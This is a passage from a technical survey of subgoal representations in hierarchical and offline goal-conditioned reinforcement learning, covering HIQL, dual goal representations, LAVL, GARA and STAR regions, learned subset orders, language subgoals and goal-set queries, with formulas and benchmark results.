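HESS and HLPS learn a subgoal space while the agent is collecting experience. In offline goal-conditioned learning, the agent must instead learn from a fixed dataset of trajectories how to reach whatever goal state a user later specifies. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a two-level agent for this setting and took its subgoal space from inside the agent's value function.

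### How soon the agent can reach a goal

The value function V(s, g) estimates how soon the agent can reach goal g from state s. Every step before the goal earns −1, so if g is d steps away and outcomes are deterministic, the best possible value is

V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away, −95.1 for one 300 steps away and −100 for one the agent can never reach.

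To train V, HIQL takes a recorded move from s to s′ and pairs it with a goal g from the dataset, usually a later state in the same trajectory or a random state. It then computes the error r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g), where r is the reward. The squared error is weighted by 0.7 if the error is positive and 0.3 if it is negative, which pulls V towards the better outcomes in the data. The calculation uses no actions, so HIQL can also learn V from state-only recordings, such as videos. But if outcomes are partly random, V's estimates become too high, because the training doesn't distinguish lucky outcomes from ones the agent could have chosen.

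### HIQL step by step

The value function contains a goal encoder φ, so V(s, g) is really V(s, φ(g)). The encoder outputs ten numbers scaled to a fixed length. These codes form the subgoal space. Training then has three parts:

1. HIQL trains V and φ together, as above.
2. The manager learns to output φ(s_{t+k}), the code of the state that a recorded trajectory reached k steps after s_t. Each example has the weight exp(β[V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]), where g is the final goal.
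3. The worker sees s_t and the code φ(s_{t+k}), and learns to output the recorded action. Its examples have the weight exp(β[V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})]).

Both policies therefore imitate the data, giving more weight to examples that made more progress. HIQL sets β to 1 and, for most tasks, k to 25.

Suppose a subgoal is 10 steps away. With exact values, an action that takes the agent one step closer has a weight of 2.49 and one that takes it a step further away has a weight of 0.40, so the worker imitates the first about six times as strongly. If the goal were 300 steps away, the weights would be 1.05 and 0.95, and a single policy would barely favor the better action. The manager's comparison is easier at that distance, because a state 25 steps closer has a weight of about 4.1 and one 25 steps further away about 0.34.

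Errors in V make distant goals harder still. Park and colleagues analyse a corridor in which these errors grow in proportion to distance. With errors of 10 per cent and a goal 100 steps away, their formulas give a single policy a 44 per cent chance of choosing the wrong direction. With subgoals ten steps away, the chance is at most 16 per cent. The analysis assumes that errors at neighbouring states are independent, which is unlikely for a smooth neural network. However, Park and colleagues found that errors also grew with distance in image-based mazes. For goals at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, HIQL chose the correct action 60 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a single policy.

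The dataset stores states rather than subgoals, so HIQL recomputes the subgoal codes whenever it trains. This avoids a problem in online learning, where stored subgoals become outdated as the representation drifts.

### Progress instead of latent distance

HIQL compresses only the goal and gives V the end state s′ in full, so it never measures how far φ(s′) is from the subgoal's code. Two end states with the same image under φ tie only when V estimates that the subgoal is equally far from both.

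For example, suppose φ keeps only the x and y of a subgoal, and an ant reaches that position on its back. In most recorded states with that code, the ant is upright. An overturned ant cannot reach those states, so an accurate V would give it a low value despite its correct position. But if the data contain no overturned ants, V's estimate for this state would be unreliable.

The worker is also less likely to discover a damaging shortcut, because it imitates recorded actions instead of searching for its own. But if the data include ants that throw themselves at a target, training may give those examples high weights because they make fast progress.

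### Which goals can share a code

Park and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and V*(s, g) can be written exactly in terms of s and the code φ(g) for every state and goal, then s and φ(g) are also enough to choose the best action. The best action leads to the neighbouring state with the highest V*, so two goals with the same values at every state also have the same best actions.

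The argument that merging goals of equal value is harmless requires the values to be equal from every state, including the goals themselves. From g₁, the value of reaching g₁ is 0. If g₂ has the same value from there, the agent has already reached g₂, so the two are the same state. An encoder that meets the condition exactly therefore merges no two distinct states. Any merging in practice comes from approximation, which the proof does not cover.

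Approximate merging can remove subgoals that the manager needs. Suppose two goals share a location, but one also requires a lamp to be on, which takes five more steps. From 300 steps away, their values are −95.1 and −95.3. Once the agent arrives with the lamp off, they are 0 and −4.9. If most states in the dataset are distant, a low-capacity encoder loses almost no accuracy by leaving out the lamp, but the manager then has no subgoal for turning it on.

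Irreversible changes are easier to preserve. When the ant is overturned, an upright goal has a value of −100, while a nearby overturned goal has a value close to 0. If the data contain enough overturned ants, losing this difference greatly increases the value loss, whereas encoding a rare switch barely reduces LESSON's loss.

The determinism condition matters more for training than for the proof. In a stochastic environment, the best action maximises the average of V* over the possible next states, and this average also depends on the goal only through φ(g). However, HIQL's method of learning V is biased in such environments.

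A more serious gap is that HIQL's implementation uses φ([g, s]), an encoder that takes the current state as well as the goal as input. Park and colleagues found that this generally worked better, perhaps because a worker in a maze needs only the subgoal's relative position, but they acknowledge that it may lose the guarantee. Such an encoder could output only the number of steps from s to g. V would still be exact, but a goal ten steps to the left and one ten steps to the right would have the same code, so the worker would lack the information to choose a direction. Merging goals of equal value is harmful here because their values are equal only from the current state.

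HIQL argues that the small code forces φ to keep information about the goal, though the value loss alone does not require φ to record the goal's direction. For image tasks, HIQL also uses the worker's loss to train φ, which improved results in the image mazes. This loss encourages φ to separate goals in opposite directions because they require different actions.

### HIQL with and without its learned space

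HIQL can also use complete states as subgoals, and comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the learned codes. The table gives normalised scores averaged over eight random seeds. The single-policy baseline, GC-IQL, also learns from a goal-conditioned value function.

| Dataset | Single policy | HIQL, full-state subgoals | HIQL, learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, diverse | 50.7 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
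| AntMaze ultra, play | 29.8 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| Kitchen, partial | 39.2 | 46.3 | 65.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 51.3 | 36.8 | 67.7 |
| CALVIN | 7.8 | 23.4 | 43.8 |

In the ant mazes, most of the improvement comes from having two levels, and the learned codes add little or reduce the score. The codes help much more in Kitchen and CALVIN, where a robot arm operates objects such as drawers, switches and a microwave. The difference in CALVIN is uncertain, however, because scores vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39.5 for the learned codes.

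The ant tasks specify only x and y, but the goal is a full state. The researchers fill in the remaining coordinates from the first observation in the dataset, so the agent also aims for an arbitrary posture that has no effect on its score.

### A goal as a list of travel times

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state. When outcomes are deterministic, this distance is the smallest number of steps needed to reach the goal. In a corridor of four states, the goal of reaching state 1 is represented as (0, 1, 2, 3), and state 2 as (1, 0, 1, 2). The Laplacian instead describes links between states without reference to the best route.

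They prove that this list contains enough information for an optimal policy, without assuming deterministic outcomes. They also prove that two noisy observations of the same underlying state have the same list. For example, two camera images of a robot in one pose get the same description even if their pixels differ. Merging them is harmless in this case, because under the theorem either image counts as reaching the goal.

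The practical algorithm is an approximation that trains a value function of the form ψ(s) · φ(g), with separate encoders for states and goals, and then gives φ(g) to an existing learning algorithm. Its reward compares whole observations, which weakens the link with the theorem. Suppose each recorded trajectory has its own wallpaper. No recording leads from one wallpaper to another, so training pushes the value of a goal with different wallpaper towards −100, wherever the robot is. An accurate value function would therefore have to encode the wallpaper. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that noise depends only on the current underlying state, which rules out a persistent background. HIQL has the same weakness because its reward also compares whole states.

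Park and colleagues report that dual representations consistently improved results across 20 tasks in OGBench, a public benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning. They tested these representations with single-policy learners, not with a manager that has to output them.

### Exact, learned and random goal codes

If travel times make a goal code good, exact ones should work better than learned ones. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this in OGBench mazes, where they could compute exact distances. They compared exact and learned dual codes in nine settings, with two to eight seeds each. They found no clear difference in six settings, while the exact codes did better in two and worse in one.

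They then replaced the distances with random numbers, giving each maze cell its own fixed code. On the large ant maze, with a single-policy learner called GCIVL, the success rates were:

- 32.2 per cent with learned codes
- 30.0 per cent with exact distances
- 31.9 per cent with random codes
- 15.7 per cent with the raw goal

On this task, the code may therefore improve on raw goals because it makes locations easy to tell apart, whether or not it represents distance.

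Adding the random code to the agent's own state gave a success rate 39.6 points higher than adding it to the goal. A simpler method, expanding the agent's x and y into 256 wave-like features, raised the score with learned goal codes from 32.2 to 83.9 per cent. With these features, learned codes still scored 12.9 points higher than raw goals. The benefits did not extend to robot-arm tasks, and Sakib and colleagues have no settled explanation for the benefits.

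This is strong evidence that accurate distances matter little to a single policy in these mazes. It is weaker evidence about subgoal spaces, because a person or the environment gives a single-policy agent its goal, whereas a manager has to produce a code itself. When codes are random, neighbouring cells have unrelated ones, so a slightly wrong output might not correspond to any cell. Dwiel and colleagues' experiment with an unused fourth number showed that such a flaw can ruin a two-level agent while leaving a single policy unharmed.

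### Values that leak through walls

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace many failures to errors in V itself. In their maze plots, an ordinary network gives high values to states that are close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall makes the route long. A manager using these values would favour subgoals on the wrong side of the wall.

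Their method, LAVL, keeps HIQL's two policies but changes the value function to

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(φ(g))‖

Here φ(g) is again a subgoal code of ten numbers, but φ takes only the goal as input, as in HIQL's original theory. The other two encoders map the state and the code into a 64-dimensional space. The worker's score for one step is still the change in V, which now equals the reduction in distance in this larger space. Two end states get the same score if they are equally far from the subgoal in that space.

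With separate encoders, the distance from a ledge to the ground below can differ from the distance back up, whereas a single encoder with Euclidean distance would make them equal. LAVL also penalises changes in V between consecutive states that are much larger than one step's worth.

The new value function helps with distant goals because it stays accurate at high discount factors. With γ = 0.99, one step towards a goal 300 steps away changes the exact value by 0.05. With γ = 0.999, which LAVL uses in mazes, the change is 0.74. Ordinary networks became unreliable at such high discount factors and sometimes ordered states along a correct route little better than chance.

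### Scores on OGBench

The table gives the success rates Kang and colleagues report, in per cent, averaged over eight seeds. The "navigate" datasets contain long trajectories, while the "stitch" datasets contain short ones that the agent must combine. GCIVL learns values the same way as HIQL but trains a single policy. OTA is a variant of HIQL that gives the manager a separate value function with longer time steps.

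| Dataset | GCIVL | Best single-policy method | HIQL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze large, navigate | 16 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
| AntMaze giant, navigate | 0 | 16 | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
| HumanoidMaze giant, navigate | 0 | 3 | 12 | 92 | 83 |
| Cube, one block | 53 | 68 | 15 | 9 | 83 |
| Cube, two blocks | 36 | 40 | 6 | 3 | 42 |
| Scene (drawers, locks and a cube) | 42 | 51 | 38 | 30 | 88 |

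HIQL's fall from 65 to 2 on the giant ant maze shows how much it depends on long trajectories. Its manager learns only from pairs of states k steps apart in the same trajectory. To plan across trajectories, HIQL needs V to carry information through the states they share, and small errors accumulate along the way. No value function can fill in a route if the data contain no states that connect its parts.

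Kang and colleagues claim that LAVL gets the best result on 20 of 22 datasets, but this count depends on which scores are used for a competing method, CGCIVL. CGCIVL's official code uses hand-picked features, such as x and y, or a single policy on some tasks, and its official scores beat LAVL on three datasets. Kang and colleagues reran it with learned subgoals and two levels throughout. On the giant stitch maze with a point robot, its score dropped from 81 to 47, with wide variation between runs. They attribute such drops in the point mazes to the loss of the hand-picked coordinates. Learning a subgoal space can still be a disadvantage when x and y describe the task completely.

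### How much of the gain comes from the subgoal space

LAVL changes both the value function and the subgoal code, so its lead over HIQL does not measure the effect of the code alone. One variant separates the two by giving only the manager the new value function and keeping HIQL's worker, subgoal codes and lower-level value function. On two maze datasets where HIQL's success rate was close to zero, this variant raised it to over 80 per cent, and the full method did better still. Most of the improvement in those mazes therefore came from the manager choosing better subgoals within HIQL's subgoal space.

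The new value function also helps without a manager. In three-seed tests, it raised GCIVL's score from 16 to 52 per cent on the large ant maze and from 53 to 68 per cent on the one-block task. With two levels, HIQL scored 15 on the one-block task and LAVL scored 79. On Scene, HIQL scored 38 and LAVL scored 87, although another table in the paper lists HIQL at 69 on that task.

Kang and colleagues also replaced their value function with three alternatives, including one that uses a single encoder for states and goals. The alternatives came close to LAVL in the giant mazes, with both the ant and the humanoid, but did much worse with the robot arm. The comparison is not quite even, because the alternatives pass the current state as well as the goal through the ten-number code, while LAVL's state encoder receives the whole state. Losing details of the current state could hurt a robot arm more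 than a maze agent, so the form of the distance may not explain the whole gap.

For image tasks, HIQL passes the worker's gradient into the encoder φ. Kang and colleagues found that adding the manager's gradient improved maze results further, but that policy gradients helped only slightly overall. They use neither gradient for the robot arm. These gradients can be very large because the imitation weights are exponentials, so Kang and colleagues divide the weights by their average in each batch.

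The worker's loss pushes φ towards different codes for subgoals that need different actions. The manager's loss falls when codes are easy to predict, so on its own it could lead φ to give every state the same code. The value loss and the worker's loss counteract this collapse.

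## Subgoals that name sets of states: regions, subset orders and sentences

HIQL's ten-number codes can merge distinct goals as a by-product of approximation, without anyone choosing which ones. Other methods let the manager choose a set of states explicitly. The manager can specify the set with a box in the state space, a learned code that covers more specific codes, or a sentence that is true of many states. The subgoal then directly defines which states count as reaching it, so there is no need to derive them from a map and a tolerance.

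### Splitting a region whose states behave differently

In *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent plans over subgoal regions that a user provides, and the paper leaves automatic discovery to future work. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) introduced GARA, an agent that learns its regions. GARA divides the state space into non-overlapping boxes. The manager picks a box and the worker tries to enter it.

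The division should have what Zadem and colleagues call the reachability property. Let R_k(G, G′) be the set of states where the worker can end up after starting anywhere in region G and aiming for region G′ for k steps. The property requires this set to lie either entirely inside G′ or entirely outside it. If the worker reaches G′ from only some of the states in G, GARA splits G.

For example, suppose G covers x and y from 0 to 4, and G′ covers x from 4 to 8 and y from 2 to 4. If the worker responds to the subgoal G′ by moving 4 units to the right, half of the area it can reach lies in G′. GARA then halves G. If it cuts G at y = 2, the worker always succeeds from the upper half and always fails from the lower half, so the two halves become separate regions. The manager can now send the worker to the upper half first.

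The same researchers give the full algorithm in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023). A neural network learns to predict where the worker will be after k steps. Given a box of starting states, a verification tool called Ai2 then estimates a set that contains all the network's predictions for that box. If most of this set lies inside the target, the box counts as reaching it, and if very little does, the box counts as missing it. Otherwise, GARA halves the box and tests each half. It runs this analysis only when the network's error has stabilised, which suggests that the worker has stopped changing much.

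GARA's worker receives the environment's reward combined with a reward for being inside the box-shaped target region. The reward for being inside is the same everywhere in the region.

The tests used mazes whose state is the agent's position and velocity in x and y. In the run that Zadem and colleagues illustrate, GARA divided only the top-left region of a U-shaped maze by velocity, separating states in which the agent was already moving right, the direction that leads to the other half of the maze. A set of regions can include velocity only where it affects what the worker can reach next, while a fixed representation map includes it everywhere or nowhere.

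Over 20 runs in this maze, GARA's success rate approached that of an agent with hand-drawn regions. HIRO and two other methods did not learn the task in the same time. GARA also learned better in a four-room maze when it started with the regions from the first maze. In a larger N-shaped maze, an agent with transferred regions beat the agent with hand-drawn regions, which were too coarse in the long middle section.

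### Adding a level between the region and the worker

GARA starts with a few very large regions, so the worker may be far from its target and rarely earn any reward. It failed to learn Ant Maze. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024), in *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, addressed this with STAR, which has three levels:

- The Commander picks a region every 30 steps and learns from the task reward.
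- The Tutor picks a point every 10 steps, and its reward is minus the ant's distance from the centre of the Commander's region.
- The Controller moves the ant, and its reward is minus the distance to the Tutor's point.

In STAR, the worker is the Controller, which gets the ordinary reward. Neither its reward nor the Tutor's depends on the region's boundary. Suppose the region covers x from 0 to 8 and y from 0 to 2, so its centre is (4, 1). An ant at (7.5, 1) is inside the region but 3.5 from the centre, so the Tutor gets a reward of −3.5. An ant at (4, 3) is outside the region but only 2 from the centre, so the Tutor gets −2. Zadem and colleagues use a reward for being inside the region in their proofs, but they replaced it in the agent because a reward that sparse is hard to learn from. The mismatch between the Tutor's reward and being inside the region shrinks as the regions get smaller.

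A designer still chooses the coordinates in which STAR draws its regions. These are x and y for Ant Maze, and x, y and z for Ant Fall, where z shows whether the ant has fallen into the chasm. The third task, Ant Maze Cam, blocks the upper half of the maze until the ant stands in a certain area and faces a camera. Its regions use x, y and three orientation angles. STAR can learn where height or orientation matters, but only if the designer has included that coordinate. In Ant Fall, for example, the agent eventually divided the regions above the chasm by height.

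Over ten runs on each task, STAR achieved higher success rates than GARA, HIRO, HRAC and LESSON, in fewer steps. LESSON failed on Ant Maze Cam, which Zadem and colleagues attribute to its slowness objective, because the ant's orientation can change quickly. But LESSON had to learn that orientation mattered, while STAR's designer supplied the angles. HIRO and HRAC also use hand-picked coordinates, so comparing STAR with them gives better evidence for using regions as subgoals, although STAR's extra level of hierarchy may explain part of the gain.

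STAR's subgoal space changes during training, but more mildly than the drifting maps that HESS and HLPS try to stabilise. When a region splits, the old region is still the union of its two parts. The Commander stores its value estimates in a table and copies most of them to both halves. For the move that prompted the split, the half from which the agent can reach the target gets the highest estimate in the table for that target, and the other half gets the lowest.

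STAR's test for splitting may be stricter than necessary. GARA divides the overlap between the reached set and the target by the size of the reached set. STAR's published formula divides it by the size of the target and requires a ratio of at least 0.7. If the worker always ends in the same tenth of the target, GARA's ratio is 1 but STAR's is 0.1, so STAR would split a region from which every attempt succeeds. A minimum size for the parts prevents the splitting from continuing indefinitely.

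### A bound on the loss from using regions

Zadem and colleagues also bound how much value an agent can lose by choosing regions instead of exact states. The bound applies to GARA and STAR, and it compares optimal policies, so it does not cover mistakes made during learning. It assumes that:

- the environment is deterministic
- the task reward is minus the distance to the target
- the agent can move at most R_max in one step
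- the exact states that the best manager would choose, one every k steps, lie in different regions
- from anywhere in one of these regions, the worker reaches the next one in k steps
- the reward varies by at most ε within the final region.

If no two states in the same region are more than B apart, the loss is at most

(kR_max + B) × (1 − γ^(mk+1))/(1 − γ)

where m is the number of manager decisions. The reasoning is simple. Compare an agent that follows exact subgoals with one that follows regions. Every k steps, both are in the same region, so they are at most B apart. In between, each moves at most R_max per step, and they have to be back in a common region by the next decision. They can therefore drift apart by at most another kR_max, halfway between decisions. The second factor adds up this gap over the episode, with discounting.

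Suppose γ = 0.99, k = 30, m = 10, R_max = 0.2 and B = 8. The gap is then at most 6 + 8 = 14 units at each step, and the total loss is at most about 1,330. An ant must come within 5 units of the target to succeed in Ant Maze, so this bound does not guarantee success. Even with very small regions, the gap could be 6 units. If the regions have no size limit, a weaker version of the bound allows the gap to grow until the middle of the episode, when it could reach 60 units, which is more than the width of the maze.

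A second theorem states that a finite number of splits produces regions that meet the conditions, provided the final region already meets the ones that concern it. But the agent checks reachability with a learned network and approximate thresholds, so it can't confirm that its own regions meet them. The choice of coordinates can also make the conditions impossible to meet. If regions use only x and y, the same region contains upright and overturned ants. The overturned ants may be unable to reach the next region, and no split along x or y will separate them from the upright ones.

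Cipollone and colleagues' bound has a similar condition, but their agent cannot change its regions when the condition fails, whereas GARA and STAR can split them.

### Learning which goals contain others

Boxes are impractical when the agent observes images. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* (2026) instead learns a latent space of specific and abstract goals, and an order over them that shows which goals fall under which. It addresses agents that have no external reward and usually take past observations as goals. An image can be too specific as a goal because it includes irrelevant background, or too vague because several places look the same.

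*Contrastive Goal Representation Learning for Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (Wurzberger, Gottwald and Braun, 2025) describes a closely related method in more detail. A recurrent network reads a sequence of observations of any length, one at a time, and turns it into a discrete code. A second learned function, the energy E(g_a, g_b), should be close to zero if the code g_a comes from a subset of the observations that produced the code g_b, in which case g_a counts as a special case of g_b.

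As a simplified example of how such a function can represent an order, suppose codes are rows of ones and zeros, and E counts the places where g_a has a one and g_b has a zero. Let a position by the door have the code (1, 0, 0), a position by the window (0, 1, 0), and a walk through the whole room (1, 1, 0). Then E(door, room) = 0 and E(room, door) = 1, so the door falls under the room but not the reverse. The smallest code that covers both door and window is (1, 1, 0), which represents their union. Wurzberger and colleagues learn the energy function from data and find unions and intersections by searching for codes with suitable energies.

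The order means different things depending on what the agent observes. If the agent observes exact positions, a longer sequence covers more places and gives a more abstract goal. If it sees only its immediate surroundings, one view of a corner could come from any corner, and a longer sequence helps to identify which one because it matches fewer places. Wurzberger and colleagues recognise that specific and abstract goals differ between the two cases and aim to represent both in one space.

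*Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* reports that, in navigation and robotic manipulation experiments, its agents had higher task success and generalised better to new tasks than agents limited to goals taken from observations. These results support using abstract goals, but the experiments did not test a manager that has to choose them. Such a manager could start with a broad goal and move to more specific goals within it. It would need to know which of those the worker could reach, and the subset relation alone does not show this.

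### Sentences as subgoals

A sentence such as "the red ball is in front of the blue cube" describes many arrangements of objects, including some that look nothing alike. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a manager to give such instructions to a worker that pushes objects around a simulated surface. A checker Ψ(s, g) returns 1 if instruction g is true in state s and 0 otherwise. It can be a program, a person or a model that answers questions about images. The worker's reward for a move from s to s′ is

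1 if Ψ(s′, g) = 1 and Ψ(s, g) = 0, and 0 otherwise

so the worker earns a reward only when its move makes the instruction true. It earns nothing for keeping it true. Under this formula alone, a worker that kept the same instruction could even earn more by undoing an arrangement and restoring it.

There is no obvious way to measure how close an arrangement is to satisfying a sentence, so the worker gets no reward for partial progress. Jiang and colleagues therefore adapt hindsight relabelling to language. If the worker fails to carry out its instruction but leaves a cyan ball behind a green sphere, the agent stores the experience again with an instruction that describes this result. Without relabelling, the worker performed much worse.

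*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) similarly applies hindsight to goals written as sets of logical facts. It compares three kinds of relabelled goal: complete states, subsets of the original goal, and "lifted" subsets that replace objects with variables. For example, "block A is on block B" could become "some block is on another". Agents trained with either kind of subset learned general policies for large problems with sparse rewards, because the relabelled goals formed a curriculum from easy to hard.

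Jiang and colleagues first trained the worker on 600 instructions, which they paraphrased into more than 10,000. The manager then learned to choose among 80 instructions, or 240 in a more varied environment, and the worker took five steps for each. The three main tasks required arranging, ordering or sorting objects, and gave a reward only when every condition held. Over three runs, the hierarchy solved all three tasks, a single-level agent solved two, and HIRO solved none. But HIRO did not have the checker or the descriptions of each scene, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using sentences as subgoals.

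Another of their experiments separates the set of states from the way the manager specifies it. The researchers replaced each sentence with a code from an autoencoder that could reconstruct the sentence perfectly. The checker still determined success, so each subgoal's set of states and the rewards stayed the same. The table shows the average number of instructions completed per 100-step episode.

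| Instructions | Sentences | Autoencoder codes |
|---|---|---|
| Random 70 per cent, used in training | 21.5 | 6.3 |
| Remaining 30 per cent | 21.5 | 5.8 |
| Without "red" in the first half, used in training | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| With "red" in the first half, new to the worker | 8.1 | 0.8 |

The worker learned much more from sentences, which share words and structure, than from codes that contained the same information. It completed some instructions that used "red" in a place where the word had never appeared during training. Two subgoal spaces can therefore define the same rewards and still differ greatly in how well a worker learns.

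A subgoal given as a sentence doesn't constrain anything the sentence leaves out. One of the tasks requires ten relations between pairs of objects to hold at once. While completing the tenth, the worker can break the third without losing reward, and because it was trained separately from the manager, it has never had a reason to protect earlier work. The manager has to learn to order its instructions so that this doesn't happen, or to repeat some of them.

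*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides subgoals by object instead. On offline tasks with several objects, its subgoals changed about one object at a time, compared with about three for the baselines. On the hardest task, its success rate was 150 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. A subgoal that also specifies where the other objects should stay gives the worker an incentive not to disturb them, which a sentence about two objects does not.

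### When an image or a sentence defines a reward

A controller can take an image or a sentence as an instruction without receiving a reward for satisfying it. If it learns purely by imitation, training pairs each instruction with recorded actions and penalises any difference from them, so the instruction selects which behaviour to copy. Two outcomes that satisfy the instruction equally well may have very different losses, and training does not reward the controller for finding a new way to satisfy it.

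HWM, the planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, uses neither method, because it searches for actions that lead to its latent subgoals and has no worker to train. In Zhang and colleagues' H-JEPA, another planner of this kind, each state the lower level predicts has to be close to the subgoal for the same moment, so a plan that reaches the right place too early or too late can score worse.

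An image does define a reward in *GoalLadder* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to help discover the goal. As the agent explores, GoalLadder rates candidate images by how well they fit the task and rewards the agent for getting closer to the best one in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The reward for reaching other states therefore depends on how the autoencoder represents them. If it left out a small object, like the puck in the RIG example, the object's position wouldn't affect the reward, even if it had affected the ratings. GoalLadder updates its stored rewards to match a new top-rated image only periodically, so that one bad rating doesn't disrupt training.

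### Choosing the precision after training

An open choice of set also allows the same trained agent to work with different definitions of success. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, give a policy a goal state g and a query q, a row of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates that count. A state s′ reaches the goal if

(1/n) × the sum over marked coordinates of (s′_i − g_i)² ≤ ε_q

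where n is the number of marked coordinates and ε_q is the tolerance for that query. For the ant in the earlier example, a query could mark x, y and the torso's tilt and leave the joints free. HSD-3's manager also chooses which features count, but from five that a designer picked. Here the main version of the method draws random sets and blocks of coordinates during training, so nobody has to say what each coordinate means.

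A state reached in the data is an example of success for every set that contains it, so the method can use one recorded move to train the policy on many queries.

Vélez García and colleagues tested this with five offline learning algorithms, none of which had a manager. On tasks where a robot arm moves objects, average success rose from 24.5 per cent with full-state goals to 55.0 per cent with queries. Agents trained only on the coordinates the task required scored 60.6 per cent. In mazes with a point robot, where little of the state is irrelevant, all three versions scored about 47 per cent. A plot of one successful attempt helps explain the difference. With full-state goals, the agent's estimate of the remaining distance stayed near its maximum even as the cube reached its target, because the arm's posture and other details still did not match.

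The same trained policy could control the position of a cube or the gripper, but it performed poorly when the query specified the cube's position and orientation together. Averaging the errors can also make a longer query less strict about each coordinate. With a tolerance of 0.01 and one marked coordinate, the error can be at most 0.1. With 25 marked coordinates, one of them can be off by 0.5 if the others match exactly. The designer can correct for this by setting a lower tolerance for longer queries.

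### Readable subgoals and hidden checkers

Regions and sentences are easier to inspect than a latent vector. Zadem and colleagues could draw GARA's regions on a map of the maze and see which ones the manager chose. Regions become harder to draw as coordinates are added, and the paper omits the picture for Ant Maze Cam because its regions have five dimensions. A sentence stays readable however many coordinates the state has, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this makes failures easier to diagnose.

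But the worker's reward depends on what the checker accepts, which may differ from what a person understands by the sentence. In the brick-stacking experiment, "the brick is grasped" would have been a clear subgoal, but the program's test also accepted a flipped brick. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine states that the test accepted, not just read the sentence.

A reliable checker can also be hard to obtain outside a simulation. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026) points out that an agent that sees only part of the world generally cannot observe whether it has satisfied a goal. The label for whether the goal is satisfied has to come from the environment, observable proof of success, hindsight, or a model of what the agent cannot see. Otherwise, the agent has to learn to judge success from indirect evidence, and any mistakes it makes become mistakes in the worker's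 reward.
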